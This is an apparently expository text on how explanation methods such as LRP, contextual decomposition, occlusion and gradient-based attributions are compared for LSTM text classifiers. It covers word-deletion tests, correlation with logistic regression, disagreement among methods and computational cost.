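The test comes from image classification, where researchers blank out pixels in order of relevance. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* applied it to LRP on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes with 46.3% accuracy. It used the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, scored each word's relevance to the sentence's true class, and then set up to five word embeddings to zero.

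In sentences that the network classified correctly, the experiment deleted the words with the highest relevance first, which should lower accuracy. In misclassified sentences, it started with the words that counted most strongly against the true class, which should raise accuracy. Accuracy starts at 100% in the first group and at 0% in the second, so any deletion that changes predictions seems to work. The experiment therefore also deleted words at random for comparison, averaging the results over ten runs.

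LRP's order changed accuracy the most in both groups. The squared gradient did worse than random on the misclassified sentences. It is never negative, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly matter, such as "into", "a" and "of", rather than to words that oppose the true class. The version of LRP that shares out the biases so that relevance is exactly conserved did slightly worse than the default.

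In 2019 Arras and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same network with more methods. They cut up to three words out of each sentence and joined up the rest. Setting the embeddings to zero gave similar results. They reported each method's change in accuracy, $\Delta$, on a scale where random deletion is 0 and occlusion measured on probabilities is 100:

$$100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}.$$

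If random deletion lowered accuracy by 10 points and occlusion by 50, a method that lowered it by 36 would score 65.

| Method | Supporting words removed | Opposing words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, on the probability | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, on the score | 96 | 50 |
| CD | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
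| LRP, absolute value | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |

The standard deviations were as high as 16 points for supporting words and 5 for opposing words, so the four best methods in the first column are too close to rank. Gradient × input is about 30 points behind LRP, a gap that is harder to attribute to noise. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* removed up to five words and ranked the methods in much the same order.

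The other three LRP rules did little better than random deletion, as they had in the arithmetic tests. The proportional rule may not have had its best setting, because its stabiliser was the smallest of seven values that kept the numbers stable, not the one that gave the best result. But a different stabiliser would have to improve the result by 82 points to close the gap.

### Why opposing words are harder to find

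In the second column, every other method scores at most half as well as occlusion on the probability. Correcting a misclassified sentence requires the true class to score higher than the predicted one, so both scores matter. LRP, CD, gradients and score-based occlusion explained only the true class's score.

Suppose the true class scores 1.0, the predicted class 1.5, and the other classes far lower. Deleting one word would raise the two scores to 1.5 and 2.1, and deleting another would change them to 1.2 and 0.9. Score-based occlusion deletes the first word, because that raises the true class's score by 0.5 instead of 0.2, but the prediction stays wrong. Occlusion on the probability deletes the second, which raises the true class's probability from 0.38 to 0.57 and corrects the prediction.

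An obvious remedy is to explain the difference between the two scores. Murdoch and colleagues did this for display in their two-class networks, subtracting one class's CD score from the other's. It made little difference there, since they found that the result was essentially the same as either score up to a factor of two. It could matter more with five classes, but none of the variants in the table does it. LRP and CD may therefore have done poorly partly because they were used to explain a single class's score.

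### What the deletion test rewards

Occlusion deletes a word and records the change in the model's output. The test also deletes words and records the change in accuracy, which favors occlusion. Arras and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, and for this reason they put occlusion at the top of their scale. LRP and CD don't have this advantage, so their scores of 97 and 92 are more impressive than occlusion's 100.

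Occlusion doesn't give the best possible deletion order, however, because it tests one word at a time while the experiment removes up to three. If two words each provide enough evidence for a prediction, deleting either one changes nothing and occlusion gives both a low score, as it did with the two a's in Hao's string "aacb". Finding the best three words to delete from a 20-word sentence requires trying all 1,140 combinations. This takes little compute for a small LSTM, and it would show how far even occlusion falls short of the best deletions.

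Random deletion, which sets the zero of the scale, is also an easy baseline to beat because it mostly removes words that carry no sentiment. A list of strongly positive and negative words would probably beat it without using the network, so a score above 0 is weak evidence that a method reflects the network's computation. Comparing the methods with such a list would be a harder test. Adding word position to the list might improve it further, since in the 2017 experiments most relevance fell in the second half of the sentence for every class except "neutral".

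The test also uses only the order of the attributions, not their size. In the two-word network, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, CD and all four LRP rules rank "not" as the strongest evidence for a negative prediction. Deleting "not" reverses the prediction, so all of them would pass, even though their scores for "not" range from −0.14 to −1.01. The arithmetic tests are stricter in this respect because they compare the values themselves.

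### Sentences the network has never seen

A sentence with three words missing is often ungrammatical, so the network may be reacting to the unfamiliar input, as it may with occlusion. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* acknowledges that the shortened sentences may be partly broken, but prefers deleting words to zeroing them because the remaining text is more natural. Both methods gave similar results, which is reassuring, although neither produces normal sentences.

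Conversely, a small change in a model's prediction after a deletion doesn't prove that the deleted words were unimportant. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, cite work by Feng and colleagues in which models stayed confident after losing most of their input, even when the few remaining words looked like nonsense to people.

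One response is to retrain the network on the shortened data, so that it is no longer unfamiliar. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, describe a test by Hooker and colleagues called "Remove and Retrain", which removes the inputs that an explanation ranked highest before retraining. But the retrained network may learn to rely on words that the original ignored. If a review contains both "awful" and "boring", a network that used only "awful" could be retrained to use "boring" with no loss of accuracy, and the test would wrongly count "awful" as unimportant.

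Arras and colleagues also compared the methods without deleting words. They multiplied each word's embedding by its relevance, added up the results to make a vector for the whole sentence, and plotted the vectors of all the test sentences in two dimensions. LRP's plot looked the most orderly, with neutral sentences lying between positive and negative ones. However, they computed the relevance for each sentence's true class, because the network so often predicted the wrong one. Every vector therefore already contained information about the label, which could explain some of the order in the plots.

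LRP's developers ran all of these deletion experiments, which is a reason for caution about the 97 for signal-take-all. It is less of a concern for the 92 for CD, a competing method that they tested using code published by CD's developers. Poerner and colleagues, who proposed a method of their own, also found that LRP did well on hybrid documents and verb agreement. The table omits integrated gradients because Arras and colleagues considered earlier evidence against it sufficient.

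### Agreement with a linear model

Murdoch and colleagues judged word scores by another standard. They measured how well the scores each method extracted from the LSTM correlated, for words in the validation set, with the coefficients of their logistic regression, which ignores word order. They argue that people generally trust a linear model's coefficients as explanations if the model is accurate enough.

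| Method | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

CD ranks first on SST, narrowly ahead of integrated gradients, and second on Yelp, behind the older cell decomposition. It beats leave-one-out and gradient × input on both datasets. CD had a large lead over occlusion on SST, but occlusion did slightly better than CD on the LSTM that Jin and colleagues tested.

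Arras and colleagues reject this standard because an LSTM takes word order into account, so a model that ignores order can't show what a word should contribute in one. In the two-word network, CD gives "good" nearly the same score with and without "not", as a linear model would, while LRP gives it a much lower score after "not". CD's scores are better by the linear standard, but LRP's may more accurately reflect how much "good" added to the memory.

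The objection is right about individual sentences, but the correlation is still of some use. On SST the logistic regression was only four points less accurate than the LSTM, so a linear model can probably learn much of what the LSTM learned. A method would be suspect if its scores were unrelated to the linear coefficients, and equally suspect if they correlated perfectly, because they would then reflect nothing the LSTM learned about context. The test can expose a very poor method, but a difference between 0.72 and 0.76 is weak evidence that one method is more faithful than another.

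### A comparison that favours gradients

Atanasova and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on LSTMs, convolutional networks and BERT, though not LRP or CD. The networks had three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (e-SNLI), rating film reviews that average 835 tokens, and rating the sentiment of tweets. To test faithfulness, they replaced from 0% to 100% of the words with a mask token, in steps of 10% and starting with the most relevant, and calculated the area under the network's performance curve. A lower area is better, because performance should fall early if the ranking is right.

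| Method, on the LSTMs | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, length of the vector | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Gradient, length of the vector | 38.3 | 36.2 | 37.2 |
| Gradient × input, averaged | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 |
| Shapley value sampling | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 |
| LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Occlusion | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 |

The paper gives one random baseline for all the architectures, with scores of 56.1, 49.3 and 56.5. Its printed formula measures the drop in performance, so higher scores would be better, but in its caption and conclusions, lower is better. The film review results support the caption. The LSTM's F1 score on the reviews (a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes) was only 0.57 before any masking, so an average drop of 0.45 would take it far below the 0.36 of an LSTM with random weights.

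These results reverse part of the ranking on SST. Averaging gradient × input over an embedding's dimensions puts words in the same order as the sum that Arras and colleagues used, and the length of the gradient gives the same order as its square. The two studies therefore compared the same two rankings. Gradient × input did better on SST (66 to 35), but the plain gradient did better on all three later tasks. Occlusion was at the top of the table on SST and near the bottom on the later tasks.

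The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. The SST experiment removed at most three words and treated correctly classified and misclassified sentences separately. The later study masked words until none were left and pooled all the sentences. Its LSTMs also had different architectures and tasks. Neither study varied these choices one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. Deletion scores evidently depend on the network, the task and the way words are deleted, so LRP's 97 on one film-review classifier may not hold elsewhere.

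Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether networks that compute in similar ways receive similar explanations. They trained each architecture from several random starting points, added copies with random weights, and compared the distances between the networks' internal activations with the distances between their explanations. Occlusion was the most consistent method for the LSTMs on all three tasks. Because it can also come near the bottom on masking, it is hard to name one best method overall.

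Agreement with words that people marked as important was a particularly poor way to judge the methods. On e-SNLI, gradients of the trained LSTM scored 0.50 and occlusion scored 0.36. But gradients of an LSTM with random weights, which had learned nothing from the task, scored 0.41, higher than occlusion on the trained LSTM.

### Different methods pick different words

The choice of method would matter less if the methods mostly chose the same words. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news by topic: LIME, KernelSHAP (which approximates Shapley values), the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). For each method, they looked at the 11 highest-ranked words, a quarter of the average text.

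For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words appeared at the same rank in both lists. This figure understates how much the methods agree, because two lists can contain the same words in a slightly different order and have none at the same rank. The gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words. Two random lists of 11 words from a text of 44 would share 25% on average, and about 2% would match in rank. The methods therefore agree more than they would by chance, but often not enough to show which word mattered most.

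Gradient-based methods agreed with one another more than with LIME or KernelSHAP, as expected, since they start from the same gradients. Their agreement doesn't make them right, because they can all miss a word whose effect has saturated.

People have no settled way to resolve these conflicts. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often ran into disagreements. In a separate online study, 86% of the responses showed that people used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. That may help someone building a new network, but it can't show which explanation of an existing LSTM is correct.

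### What each method costs

When two methods find equally influential words, needing less computation is a good reason to prefer one. The table shows the number of LSTM steps each method needs to score every word for one class. One step processes one word, forwards or backwards. The longer text has 160 words, the average length of a Yelp review.

| Method | Passes for $T$ words | Steps, 20 words | Steps, 160 words |
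|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, LRP | 1 forward, 1 backward | 40 | 320 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 forward, 50 backward | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| CD | $T$ forward, with two parts | 400 | 25,600 |
| Occlusion | $T + 1$ forward | 420 | 25,760 |

A CD step takes more computation than an ordinary step, so CD is in practice the slower of the last two. Integrated gradients takes more computation than occlusion for a short sentence, but less for a text of more than about 100 words. LRP needs about a tenth of occlusion's steps for 20 words and slightly more than a hundredth for 160.

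Atanasova and colleagues measured the same growth with length. On their LSTMs, occlusion took over 30 times as many arithmetic operations as a gradient for tweets, and nearly 390 times as many for film reviews. Counting steps predicts a ratio of about half the text's length, which is 418 for the reviews but only about 10 for the tweets. On short texts, then, occlusion takes more operations relative to a gradient than the step count predicts.

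LRP's advantage shrinks if the user wants explanations for many classes, because LRP needs another backward pass for each class, while occlusion and CD need no extra passes. For five classes and a 20-word sentence, LRP takes 120 steps, still far fewer than occlusion's 420. The two methods take about the same number of steps when there are about as many classes as words in the sentence. A sentiment classifier has far fewer classes than that, but a language model that chooses among 50,000 words has far more, so explaining the scores of its whole vocabulary takes less computation with CD or occlusion.
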